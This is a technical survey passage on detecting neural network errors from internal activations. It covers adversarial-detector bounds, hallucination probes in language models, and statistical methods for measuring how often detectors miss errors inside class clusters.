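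We can apply the same bound to the adaptive results from the previous sections. At a distance of about 8/255 on CIFAR-10, Joe and colleagues' separate cluster gives 1 − (0.01 + 0.40 + 0.16) = 0.43, and the 2026 verifier gives 1 − (0.06 + 0.57 + 0.07) = 0.30. An accuracy of 70.8% on equal numbers of clean and altered images would mean that GraphRectify's false-alarm and miss rates add up to 58%. With a classification error of 15%, that leaves about 27%, averaged over three datasets. None of these results comes near 79%, so this check gives us no reason to doubt them.

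A detector can't be checked this way if only its AUROC is reported, and Tramèr left such detectors out. That is unfortunate, since much work on activation-based detection reports little besides AUROC.

Certified defences provide some independent support. They come with a mathematical proof that no alteration within the limit succeeds, so a better attack cannot lower their figures. On CIFAR-10, a certified classifier had 39% robust accuracy at 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255. At twice those distances, the classifier had 33% at 8/255 and the detector had 32% at 16/255. These results are close to what the theorem predicts, but they provide only two comparisons.

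### Where the check stops

The classifier in the proof can't be run in practice, because it has to search every image within e/2 of any image the detector rejects. For a CIFAR-10 image and a search distance of 4/255, each of the 3,072 colour values has up to nine options, which makes as many as 9³⁰⁷² candidates. Faster search methods exist, but none is guaranteed to find an accepted image whenever there is one.

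Failing the check casts doubt on a detector's results but doesn't refute them, because robust classification may be easy with unlimited computing power. The implied leap would then be less surprising. Tramèr concedes that nobody knows whether this is so, but he gives reasons for doubt. Adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, so its failures on new images seem to come from too little data rather than too little computation. Yet the theorem's construction needs no training data beyond what the detector used.

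The theorem implies that if no classifier can achieve a certain robust accuracy at distance e, then no detector can achieve it at distance 2e. Tramèr's text gives the distance for detectors as e/2, but the theorem supports only 2e.

Tramèr's theorem applies to a detector regardless of which activations it reads. Reading every layer, or adding a second network, can recover information that the last layer has lost, but the combined system still meets Tramèr's definition of a detector.

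However, the distance must obey the triangle inequality, which excludes some realistic attacks, such as a printed patch that covers part of an image. Researchers usually measure a patch's size by the number of adjacent pixels it changes, and that measure does not obey the inequality.

The theorem also doesn't cover outliers. It assumes that every altered input lies within a known distance of an original with a correct label, but a picture of a fox has no such original for a network trained only on cats and dogs.

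The definition gives a detector no credit for flagging ordinary mistakes, although that is what an error detector is for. If the network mistakes an unaltered image of a dog for a cat, the image counts as a failure whether the detector accepts the wrong label or rejects it. A detector could therefore be very good at catching ordinary mistakes without this implying any advance in robust classification.

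## Detecting wrong answers in language models

A language model writes its answer piece by piece, and nobody can list all the possible answers in advance, whereas an image classifier picks one label from a fixed list. Researchers still use a language model's activations to look for wrong answers, often called hallucinations. This works well for some kinds of wrong answers and badly for others, and much of the disagreement in the field comes from studies testing different kinds.

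### Which activations to read

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts one token at a time. At each layer it computes a vector of activations, called a hidden state, for every token. Llama-3.1-8B has 33 hidden states per token, counting the one that enters the first layer, and each holds 4,096 activations. A question and answer of 20 tokens therefore produce 660 hidden states, and an engineer has to choose which to use.

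The usual detector is again a linear probe. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) describes a version that takes the hidden state at one layer and one token and estimates the probability that the answer is wrong.

*Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) compares two common choices of token. The last token of the prompt can show whether the model carries a sign of a coming mistake before it writes anything, while the last token of the answer can show whether there is such a sign once the answer is finished. Earlier research summarised in *Not One Belief* (2026) found that the signal was concentrated in the tokens that give the answer, such as the name of a city in a longer sentence.

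Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, averaged the hidden states over the model's whole reply to questions about company accounts. This gave an AUROC 0.06 to 0.10 higher than using the hidden state at the last prompt token, in all six combinations of three models and two datasets. On the larger dataset, the AUROC rose with depth until about two-thirds of the way through the network and then levelled off. A hidden state depends only on its own token and the tokens before it, so a probe can run while the model is writing.

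### What takes the place of the class cluster

Each question has its own right answer, so correct answers don't form a single class, like "cat" in image classification, that a new answer can be compared with. The nearest equivalent is the region occupied by the hidden states of correct answers, whatever those answers are, but these states can be very widely spread. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan et al., 2025) measured how closely hidden states pointed in the same direction at layer 25 of LLaMA-3-8B. The average cosine similarity was about 0.2 among correct answers and about 0.5 among one large group of errors.

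Here the errors form the tighter cluster, whereas for images the reverse is usually true. Cheang and colleagues attribute this to how the model recalls facts. Its early layers gather information about the person in the question, and its middle layers pass it to the last token of the prompt. If the model has plenty of information, the last token's hidden state moves in a direction specific to that person, but if it has little, the hidden state mostly reflects the wording of the prompt, which many questions share.

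A detector that flags answers far from the average correct answer could therefore miss these errors, because they may not be far from that average. A probe trained on labelled answers can learn to recognise the cluster of errors directly.

### Errors with and without an association

Cheang and colleagues mainly argue that hidden states show whether the model is recalling something about the subject, not whether the answer is true. "Barack Obama studied in the city of Chicago" and "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago" both draw on the strong association between Obama and Chicago, but only the first is correct.

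To test the claim, they put 12,293 factual prompts to LLaMA-3-8B and to Mistral-7B. The prompts asked for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth, so the Obama example illustrates the idea but isn't one of the test questions. They then sorted the wrong answers as follows:

1. Record the probabilities P that the model gives to the possible next tokens.
2. Block attention from the tokens that name the subject, so that later tokens can't use information from them, and record the new probabilities Q.
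3. Measure the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, ½KL(P‖M) + ½KL(Q‖M), where M is the average of P and Q, and KL(P‖M) = Σ P log₂(P/M).
4. Call the error associated if the change exceeds the average change for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise.

Suppose the model gives "Chicago" a probability of 90% and blocking the subject cuts this to 10%. If we treat all other answers as one, the divergence is 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the probability falls only from 30% to 20%, the divergence is 0.01.

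| Answers | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated errors | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated errors | 7,381 | 7,655 |

Associated errors make up 16% of LLaMA's 8,787 errors and 14% of Mistral's. Their share is much larger for well-known people. Cheang and colleagues divided the subjects into three groups by visits to their Wikipedia pages. In LLaMA's least popular group, 1% of all answers were associated errors and 94% were unassociated ones. In the most popular group, the figures were 14% and 34%, so associated errors made up 29% of errors. If a service's users mostly ask about famous people, associated errors would probably make up more than 16% of its errors.

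### How much depends on the threshold

The 16% figure depends on the threshold in step 4. The average for correct answers is a reasonable threshold but a high one, because many correct answers must fall below it. An error counts as unassociated even if it relied on the subject as much as a slightly below-average correct answer did.

Suppose some errors rely on the subject as much as correct answers do, with the same symmetric spread around the average. Only half of them would pass the threshold, so LLaMA's 1,406 associated errors would be half of about 2,800 such errors, or 32% of all errors. That estimate is probably too high, because the other half would make up 19% of the unassociated group. If a probe detected them with an AUROC of 0.69, as it did the associated errors, its AUROC on the rest of the group would have to be 0.99 to produce the 0.93 that Cheang and colleagues report for the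 whole group.

Lowering the threshold would raise the share of errors classed as associated. The added errors would rely less on the subject and probably be easier to detect, so the AUROC on associated errors would most likely rise too. Cheang and colleagues report results for only one threshold, so both figures should be quoted with it.

The label's meaning is also somewhat uncertain. A large change after blocking shows that the model used the subject's name, but not that it had learned anything about that person. For example, a Russian surname alone makes some first names more likely for the father. Some associated errors may therefore be guesses from the name rather than misused knowledge.

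### Detection and refusal

For each kind of error, Cheang and colleagues trained detectors on 1,000 errors and 1,000 correct answers, then tested them on 200 of each. The table gives the average AUROC for LLaMA over five random splits:

| What the detector uses | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Last token's hidden state | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Hidden states of the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
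| Attention from the last token to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Mistral's last-token results were similar, at 0.92 and 0.63. In its strictest reported setting, LLaMA's last-token probe caught 84% of the unassociated errors with 4% false alarms, but only 43% of the associated errors with 23% false alarms.

A pooled test would hide much of this difference. The AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.69, weighted by the two groups' natural shares of 84% and 16%, average 0.89, which would make the detector look good.

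The hidden states of associated errors overlap heavily with those of correct answers. The silhouette coefficient, which is near 1 for well-separated clusters and near 0 for overlapping ones, was 0.002 for associated errors against correct answers and 0.40 for unassociated errors. Overlapping clusters can still differ along one useful direction, as in the earlier example with 512 activations, so the probe's score of 0.69 is better evidence of difficulty than the silhouette coefficient. That score is still clearly above chance, and a higher one may be possible, since 2,000 training examples are few for a probe with 4,096 inputs.

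Cheang and colleagues also tried refusal training, which teaches a model to decline questions that it would get wrong. After training on unassociated errors, LLaMA refused 82% of new questions of that kind, but it refused questions that led to associated errors about as often (28%) as those it had answered correctly (29.5%). When trained on associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new questions of that kind.

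### Are confident errors invisible to probes?

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) finds clearer signs of error in hidden states. It reports AUROCs of 0.904 to 1.000 for linear probes on four benchmarks and three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Methods that sample several answers and compare them never exceeded 0.541 in the same tests. That is surprisingly low, since Cheang and colleagues got 0.84 from such a method on LLaMA's unassociated errors. One likely reason is that benchmarks such as FEVER supply ready-made claims. Recognising a false claim written by someone else is a different task from catching the model's own mistake, so the near-perfect results are weak evidence that probes can do the latter.

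Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that a model makes every time. They took the model's main answer and 15 random samples, and called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same meaning. They tested four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on science and trivia questions:

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
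| Semantic entropy (how much the sampled answers differ in meaning) | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe, trained and tested on the same dataset | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe, trained on the other dataset | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

Semantic entropy cannot detect self-consistent errors, because the sampled answers all agree. The probe is also less accurate on these errors, but its AUROC is still 0.75 to 0.86, which shows that the hidden states contain information beyond the consistency of the answers. Tan and colleagues conclude that a model's own hidden states may not be sufficient to detect these errors, which is fair if "sufficient" means sufficient for reliable detection.

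The comparison may exaggerate how much harder self-consistent errors are. Most correct answers are probably consistent as well, so a probe can catch many inconsistent errors just by recognising uncertainty. Wang's experiment on company accounts avoids this by comparing wrong and right answers that are equally consistent. The models had to find figures in a filing and calculate a result, such as a growth rate. Wang called an answer confident if eight new samples all matched it, and found that 15% to 23% of the confident answers on FinQA, the larger dataset, were wrong. The AUROCs among confident answers were:

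| Model | Best single output signal | Output signals combined | Probe before the answer | Probe over the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.615 | 0.646 | 0.727 | 0.766 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.550 | 0.540 | 0.699 | 0.701 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.624 | 0.646 | 0.715 | 0.755 |

The output signals were token probabilities and the model's own true-or-false judgement of its answer. The probe's AUROC was 0.72 to 0.73 among the unsure answers, so errors were not noticeably harder to detect when the model was confident. The probe's advantage was largest on sign errors and on calculations where the model copied the right figures but got the wrong result.

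*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) criticizes much earlier work, arguing that a strong probe doesn't show what hidden states add to the signals already available from the output. Wang's results partly address this. Adding the probe to the combined output signals raised the AUROC by 0.04 to 0.09 over all FinQA answers, but by only 0.01 to 0.02 on the second dataset, TAT-QA.

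The baseline for Wang's probe is also above 0.5. In a pilot, a probe on a copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights reached 0.625, because the text contains clues about which questions are hard. Some of Cheang and colleagues' 0.69 may come from similar clues, for example if LLaMA gets dates wrong more often than names.

The probes also transfer poorly. When Wang trained them on one of the two financial datasets and tested them on the other, the AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.16, usually below that of the output signals. Since both datasets consist of questions about company accounts, a drop this large suggests that the probes had not learned to recognise false answers in general.

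### Errors on questions the model can answer

A model can also give a wrong answer to a question that it usually gets right. To find such cases, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) first asked each question six times in a standard format in *HACK*. If all six answers were right, they assumed the model knew the answer and asked again with a different introduction. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, normally named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox after an instruction to be truthful and accurate.

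In the main experiments, such changes made the models fail on about 4% to 14% of the questions they knew. To check that the models did know the answers, Simhi and colleagues added a vector that moved the activations towards those of correct answers. In one dataset, this corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions, compared with 5% to 7% of the errors on questions the model had failed in all six original attempts. The difference supports their classification, although most errors of both kinds remained.

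They found that 9% to 43% of the errors on known questions were made with high certainty, depending on the model, the dataset and the certainty measure. Methods that withhold uncertain answers did badly on these errors. Linear probes did better, and adding more such errors to the training data improved them further. A probe trained with one style of introduction also worked with the others, losing less than five percentage points. This is a narrower test of transfer than Wang's, because the questions still came from the same dataset.

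Two papers from 2026 look for the right answer inside a model as it gives a wrong one. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, added up the probability of every token that could begin the right answer. In one example, the right answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral, and the tokens "Saint", "St" and "C" together had about half of the probability. But the most likely token was "Mos", at 31%, so the model began a different answer.

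Yeom and colleagues count a wrong answer as a commitment failure if the right answer's opening tokens had a total probability of at least 20%. In instruction-tuned models, the share of errors that were commitment failures rose with model size, from 16% in the smallest models to 47% in Llama-3.1-70B. These figures overstate how often the model had the whole answer ready. In roughly 80% of commitment failures, the model chose a suitable first token and then went wrong, for instance by writing "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". A high probability for "Adam" is poor evidence that the model was about to write "Smith". The clearer cases, where the model chose a different first token, made up 10% of Llama-3.1-70B's errors and a smaller share in the other models.

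Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, searched the middle layers instead. In eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, they tested whether the hidden states favoured the first token of the right answer over those of up to eight wrong answers of the same type, such as other cities. The hidden states did so in 23% to 43% of the failures, depending on the model and the method of reading them. A control probe trained on random labels found the right token in 10% to 15% of the failures, about the rate expected from guessing among nine candidates.

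They then edited the final hidden state to give the right token the support it typically has in successful answers. After this edit, the model chose that token in 83% to 92% of the failures, but the full answer was correct in only 31% to 38% of them.

Neither of these methods works as a detector, because the researcher has to supply the right answer first. We can interpret "Honolulu" in a hidden state because we already know that Obama was born there. A detector would have to identify "Honolulu" as the right answer over "Chicago", and the presence of both names doesn't show which one is right. However, Yeom and colleagues report that commitment failures are detectable in the hidden states before the model answers, which is more directly useful.

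### Do the findings conflict?

These studies mostly concern different errors. Cheang and colleagues select errors by how much the model relied on the subject, Tan and colleagues and Wang select them by consistency, and Simhi and colleagues select errors on questions the model can normally answer. The groups probably overlap but aren't the same. A method that compares sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.62 on LLaMA's associated errors, so these errors must be at least slightly less consistent than correct answers.

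The tasks differ as well. Naming a person's father requires recalling a single fact, whereas Wang's models wrote out a calculation, which gives a probe many more tokens to examine and more ways for something to look unusual. An error in which the model departs from its normal answer may also leave signs of the competing answer, but there may be no competing answer if the model has only ever learned the wrong association.

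Researchers still disagree about how to interpret these findings. Cheang and colleagues treat hidden states as a record of recall that contains little information about truth. Wang's results are evidence against extending this view to all errors, because the probes separated right from wrong answers that were equally consistent. But the probes transferred poorly between datasets, which suggests that they learned the typical mistakes of one task rather than a general sign of falsehood. For recalled facts, a weaker version of Cheang and colleagues' claim holds up fairly well. Hidden states contain some information about whether an associated answer is true, but so far too little for a reliable detector.

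Their evidence that associated errors and correct answers share a mechanism is less independent than it looks. They acknowledge that strong attention to the subject follows from the way they chose the errors, and point to a second experiment that corrupted the subject's hidden states directly. But corrupting those states also changes what attention passes on from the subject, so a similar result is not surprising.

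### Larger and newer models

The closest test on larger models supports Cheang and colleagues. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) first trained small models on biographies of invented people, in which a surname determined details such as birthplace with probability ρ. Some detectors worked well when ρ was 0, but most of them, including linear probes, failed when ρ was 0.9 because the models confidently guessed from the surname.

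They then tested GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. To estimate the association between each question and the model's answer, they measured how often the people, places and things in both appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. All the detectors got worse as this overlap increased, and in the highest of five groups most were barely better than chance. Appearing in the same articles is a rough measure of association, but it doesn't depend on blocking attention, so the agreement between the two studies is useful evidence.

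They used GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 through an online service that doesn't expose activations, so they could measure only confidence and consistency for these models. Both rose with the overlap. This shows that confident errors of this kind persist in larger models, but not whether a probe could catch them. None of these studies tests deliberate attempts to evade a probe.

Increasing model size alone seems unlikely to solve the problem. Tan and colleagues tested models with up to 72 billion parameters and found that inconsistent errors became much rarer as models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Simhi and colleagues found that Gemma-2-27B gave wrong answers with at least as much certainty as Gemma-2-9B.

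A second model can help detect self-consistent errors, because different models tend to make different ones. Llama-3.1-70B made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues therefore fed each answer to another model, trained a probe on that model's hidden states, and combined the new probe's score with the original probe's. This raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93.

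Much of the gain may come from asking a more knowledgeable model. When Qwen2.5-72B checked science answers from Qwen2.5-7B, the best combination gave the smaller model's hidden states no weight.

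## Measuring how often the detector misses errors

An overall detection rate combines errors outside the class clusters with errors inside them, so a detector can have a decent overall rate while missing nearly every in-cluster error. An engineer has to count the two groups separately to measure how often the detector misses in-cluster errors, which takes a more careful study than the usual detector test.

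### An invented example

Suppose a network classifies 10,000 inputs and gets 500 of them wrong. Of these errors, 300 lie outside the cluster of the predicted class and 200 lie inside it. A detector catches 90% of the errors outside and 15% of those inside, and it also flags 5% of the correct inputs. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| | Correct inputs | Correct inputs flagged | Errors | Errors caught | Errors missed | Share wrong among accepted inputs |
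|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the clusters | 475 | 190 | 300 | 270 | 30 | 9.5% |
| Inside the clusters | 9,025 | 285 | 200 | 30 | 170 | 1.9% |
| All | 9,500 | 475 | 500 | 300 | 200 | 2.2% |

The detector raises 775 flags, 39% of which are correct. It catches 60% of all errors, but 170 of the 200 it misses are in-cluster errors. A detector that caught 60% of both in-cluster and other errors would have the same overall rate but miss only 80 in-cluster errors.

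The overall rate also depends on the mix of errors. If 300 of the 500 errors were in-cluster, the same detector would catch 180 + 45 = 225 of them, or 45%. In general,

overall detection rate = w · d_in + (1 − w) · d_out,

where w is the share of errors that are in-cluster, and d_in and d_out are the detection rates inside and outside. Someone who knows the two separate rates can work out the overall rate for their own mix. This assumes that the separate rates carry over, which may fail if the new in-cluster errors lie deeper than the old ones.

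As the last column shows, accepted inputs inside a cluster are wrong only 1.9% of the time, compared with 9.5% for those outside. In-cluster inputs still account for most of the missed errors because there are so many more of them.

### The study in outline

A study that measures the in-cluster miss rate could go like this:

1. Fix the network, layer, detector and threshold before looking at any test errors.
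2. Define the class clusters using correctly classified inputs that no earlier step used.
3. Collect errors of each type and check their labels.
4. Count the caught and missed errors of each type at each depth in the cluster, and give every miss rate an interval.
5. Repeat the study with other layers, networks and training runs.

An engineer who tries many layers and thresholds on the test set, then reports the best result, will make the detector look better than it is. Gogulapati avoided this by splitting the data, using one set of images to train the network and another to select which version to keep.Pinning down the detector took three more sets of 1,000 images each: one to locate the centroids, one to list candidate thresholds and one to choose among them. Gogulapati used the official test images only at the end.

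Gogulapati wanted at most 5% of the accepted predictions to be wrong. For each candidate threshold, Gogulapati calculated an exact binomial upper bound on that share, corrected for 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size. With entropy as the score, the chosen threshold accepted predictions for 846 of the 1,000 images. Fifteen of these predictions were wrong, which gave an upper bound of 4.0%. On the test set, the same threshold accepted predictions for 8,482 images, and 2.1% of them were wrong.

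The threshold therefore met its target, but that target didn't limit the miss rate. At this threshold, the detector accepted 174 of the 708 wrong predictions (25%) and flagged 11% of the correctly classified images. An engineer who needs a low miss rate should set a target for the miss rate itself.

### Measuring depth

Depth should mean the same thing for every class, layer and network, although their distances have different scales. One way to achieve this is to compare an input with held-out inputs that the network classified correctly. For an input x with predicted class c,

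depth(x) = share of held-out correct inputs of class c with scores at least as high as s(x),

where a higher score s means farther out. An input with a depth of 0.78 looks at least as typical as 78% of the correct inputs in its predicted class. If the cluster consists of all depths above 0.05, it contains about 95% of the correct inputs by construction. The engineer can then divide it into bands, such as 0.05 to 0.25, 0.25 to 0.5 and above 0.5.

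The score s should not be the detector's own score. Suppose the detector flags every input with a depth below 0.05, and the engineer uses the same score to measure depth. By definition, the detector then catches every error outside the cluster and misses every error inside it, so its in-cluster miss rate is 100% whatever the network or the data.

Gogulapati counted 48 errors in the nearest half of the images. These are exactly the errors that the distance detector misses when it flags the farthest half, so the count can show how well a detector handles errors in the nearest half only if that detector uses a different score.

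Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, offer a candidate for the second score. They estimate the density of class c around an activation vector z, scaled to length 1, as

f(z | c) = η / (V · r_c(z)^d),

where d is the number of activations and V is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. The radius r_c(z) is the distance from z within which a fixed share η of the class's training inputs lie. They use 1/f as a measure of atypicality, and a separate ratio to measure how strongly another class competes with the predicted one. Only the atypicality is suitable for measuring depth. Within a class it ranks inputs by r_c alone, so the engineer only needs to compute a nearest-neighbour distance.

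*Trust Score* is another option. *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (2018) first discards a fixed share of each class's training inputs, those in the sparsest regions. It then divides the test input's distance to the nearest other class's remaining inputs by its distance to the predicted class's remaining inputs. The second distance could measure depth, but the ratio is less suitable because it also depends on closeness to another class.

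Two distances computed at the same layer will often agree, so changing the formula may remove only part of the circularity. Measuring depth in a separately trained network would make the depth score more independent of the detector's score, but it would then show whether the image is typical in that network's activation space, which is a somewhat different question. A study should use at least two depth scores and report how strongly each correlates with the detector's score. Gogulapati's distance and confidence scores, for example, had a rank correlation of about 0.39.

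The false-alarm rate also needs measuring at each depth. In the invented example, the detector flags 15% of the errors inside the clusters and 3.2% of the correct inputs there, so it misses most in-cluster errors but still does better than chance. If it also flagged 15% of the correct inputs there, it would do no better than chance at detecting in-cluster errors.

### What existing studies report

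A limited literature search found no study that measures cluster depth independently of the detector and reports the miss rate at each depth. Several studies report related quantities, most often the error rate at different distances.

*Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (2018) found that accuracy on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 fell as the test set grew to include images with more unusual activations. *Test Sample Accuracy Scales with Training Sample Density in Neural Networks* (2021) links accuracy to how densely training inputs surround a test input. *When to Accept Automated Predictions and When to Defer to Human Judgment?* (2024) measured how far inputs were from their class centroid, using output probabilities rather than hidden activations. Correct inputs had a smaller median distance than errors in every class, but the middle halves of the two groups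 overlapped notably.

Gogulapati's counts show how steeply the error rate can rise with distance:

| Distance from the predicted class's centroid | Images | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest half | 5,000 | 48 | 1.0% |
| Next fifth | 2,000 | 109 | 5.5% |
| Next tenth | 1,000 | 112 | 11.2% |
| Next tenth | 1,000 | 192 | 19.2% |
| Farthest tenth | 1,000 | 247 | 24.7% |

An entropy detector that flagged half of the images would miss at most 8 of the 48 deepest errors, but it would also flag 46% of the correct images. If it flagged only a fifth of the images, it would miss 98 errors, which could include all 48 or none of them. Gogulapati describes an archive of saved scores, so anyone with access to it could count how many of the 48 the detector would miss.

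*What is Flagged in Uncertainty Quantification?* (Sun, van Breugel and colleagues, 2022) sorts suspicious inputs by their position in feature space. An input is an outlier if training inputs are less dense around it than around any training input. The other two categories are inputs close to correctly classified examples of another class, and inputs close to validation examples that the network wrongly gave the same label. An input can belong to both of these.

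They applied this to inputs that uncertainty methods had flagged, and the methods differed considerably. On a dataset of handwritten digits with clothing images as outliers, the 5% of inputs that an ensemble rated most uncertain were almost all outliers. A method based on random dropout rated some outliers among its most certain inputs. A future study could apply the same sorting to the errors a detector misses, which would make it similar to the study outlined above.

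*Silhouettes and quasi residual plots for neural nets and tree-based classifiers* (2021) offers class maps for displaying the results. A class map plots how far each image lies from its class against how strongly the classifier favours another class. If an engineer plotted the distance from the predicted class instead, in-cluster errors would appear together at short distances, and the engineer could open those images to see what they have in common.

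### Collecting enough errors

An evaluation should measure how often the detector misses ordinary mistakes on a random sample of the inputs that the system will receive. It should report results for outliers near the training data separately from results for those far from it, because the two groups tend to differ in how hard they are to detect. Adversarial inputs need an adaptive test, in which the attack is also designed to evade the detector.

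Collecting in-cluster mistakes can require a lot of labelling. At the rate in Gogulapati's test, finding 120 mistakes in the nearest half would take about 25,000 labelled images, and a study that split the mistakes by class would need many more.

Engineers sometimes check only the inputs that the detector flags, since people already review those, but this finds only false alarms and no misses. Checking all the flagged inputs and a random sample of the accepted ones takes less work than checking everything, and still lets engineers estimate the number of misses. In the invented example, a sample of 2,000 of the 9,225 accepted inputs would contain about 43 of the 200 misses. Scaling up that count would give an estimate of about 200 misses in total, with a standard error of about 27. The estimate for any single depth band would be less precise.

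### Checking the labels

Wrong labels can inflate the in-cluster miss rate in particular, because when the network correctly recognises a mislabelled image, that image counts as a mistake inside a cluster.

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, used two relabelings of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images to measure how often the original labels were wrong. According to the main relabeling, 11.1% of all the original labels were wrong, compared with 28% for images that one ResNet-50 got wrong and 61% for images that all 66 tested classifiers got wrong.

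CIFAR-10 has fewer wrong labels. Only 0.8% of its test labels differ from the most common human answer. But Guo found that wrong labels accounted for 5.0% to 6.5% of the apparent mistakes made by networks with 92% to 94.5% accuracy. Gogulapati's network was 92.9% accurate, so roughly 35 to 46 of its 708 mistakes may be wrong labels. If most of these lie deep in the clusters, they could account for much of the group of 48.

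Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, looked at the most confident failures of two methods on CIFAR-10 and found that the images were highly ambiguous or had wrong labels.

The people who check the labels should not see the network's answer or the detector's flag. They should check caught errors as carefully as missed ones, because removing wrong labels only from the misses would unfairly lower the miss rate. They should also check a sample of the predictions counted as correct, because some of these match a wrong label and are really errors. Guo's ImageNet figures imply that this was true of roughly 5% of the ResNet-50's apparently correct predictions.

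One checker may not be enough. On control images, the person who labelled images for Guo never rejected a correct label but missed 29% of the wrong labels. The same person marked 28% of the main images as unclear. The study can calculate the detector's miss rate twice, once counting unclear images as errors and once leaving them out.

AI models are a risky substitute for human checkers. Guo counted a label as wrong when two vision–language models both marked it as wrong. This method found 68% of the wrong labels in one group of ImageNet images, but only one of the 14 that the human checker had identified in ImageNet-A.

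### Intervals for the miss rate

Suppose a study finds 120 in-cluster errors and the detector catches 18 of them. The measured miss rate is 102/120, or 85%, but another sample of 120 would probably give a slightly different figure. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the true rate. If p is the measured rate and n the number of errors, the interval is

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n),

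with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. The same miss rate of 85% is much less certain with fewer errors:

| In-cluster errors | Caught | 95% interval for the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 64.0% to 94.8% |
| 120 | 18 | 77.5% to 90.3% |
| 200 | 30 | 79.4% to 89.3% |
| 1,000 | 150 | 82.7% to 87.1% |

With 120 errors, we can be fairly confident that the detector misses at least three in four. We can therefore reject a claim that it catches most in-cluster errors, but we can't distinguish it from a detector that misses 80% of them.

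A detector that catches every error in a test may still miss errors later. If its true miss rate is q, the chance that it catches all of n independent errors is (1 − q)^n. Setting this to 5% gives q ≈ 3/n, because −ln 0.05 ≈ 3. Catching all of 30 errors is therefore compatible with a miss rate of almost 10%, and showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 errors without a miss.

These calculations assume independent errors. Ten consecutive video frames of the same misclassified dog provide little more information than one. An engineer with such data should count each video once or calculate the interval by resampling whole videos.

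### Repeating the study

Gogulapati drew 2,000 random resamples of the test images to estimate how much adding distance to confidence and entropy lowered the AUROC. The loss was 0.042, with an interval from 0.035 to 0.049. As Gogulapati points out, this interval covers only the choice of test images, because all the scores came from one trained network. It does not measure how much the loss would vary between training runs.

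Traub and colleagues compared 13 scores, resampling the test images 500 times and averaging the results over five training runs for most datasets. For a miss rate, it would also help to report each run separately, because testing a single run on more images would not reveal how much runs vary. Suppose five runs have in-cluster miss rates of 70%, 80%, 85%, 90% and 95%. Their average is 84%, and a 95% interval for the average over many runs goes from about 72% to 96%.

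With four layers, three networks, three types of error and four depth bands, repeating the study produces 144 miss rates. Even if every 95% interval is calculated correctly, about seven will probably exclude the true rate.

*Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite* (2026), a study of automatic checks on software builds, reports that one check separated broken builds from acceptable ones with a p-value of 0.035. That would usually count as significant, but correcting for the number of checks tested raised it to 0.39. The engineer should therefore choose the main comparison in advance and treat the others as exploratory.

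### How rare errors change the meaning of a flag

The share of flags that are right depends on how common errors are. If a share π of the inputs are errors, and the detector has a detection rate d and a false-alarm rate a, then

share of flags that are right = πd / (πd + (1 − π)a).

For the detector in the invented example, with d = 60% and a = 5%:

| Share of inputs that are errors | Flags per 10,000 inputs | Flags that are right |
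|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,600 | 75% |
| 5% | 775 | 39% |
| 1% | 555 | 11% |
| 0.1% | 506 | 1% |

If the classifier improves, a larger share of the same detector's flags will be false alarms, because there are fewer errors to find. Reviewers who see 99 false alarms for every real error may stop paying attention, which would raise the effective miss rate.

The software checks illustrate this with real data. If 10% of builds were broken, the check that best separated broken builds from acceptable ones would correctly flag 2.7% of all builds and falsely flag 4.3%. A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. For example, another check flagged 174 of 175 broken builds, a detection rate of 99%, but it also flagged all 175 acceptable ones.

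If the detector was tested on balanced data, the engineer has to put the real share of errors into the formula to predict what fraction of its flags will be correct in use.

### What AUROC hides

The AUROC averages over depths and types of error. If the hypothetical detector had an AUROC of 0.97 for the 60% of errors outside the clusters and 0.65 for the 40% inside, its overall AUROC would be 0.6 × 0.97 + 0.4 × 0.65 ≈ 0.84. The AUROC also averages over all thresholds, including ones that flag half of the correct inputs.

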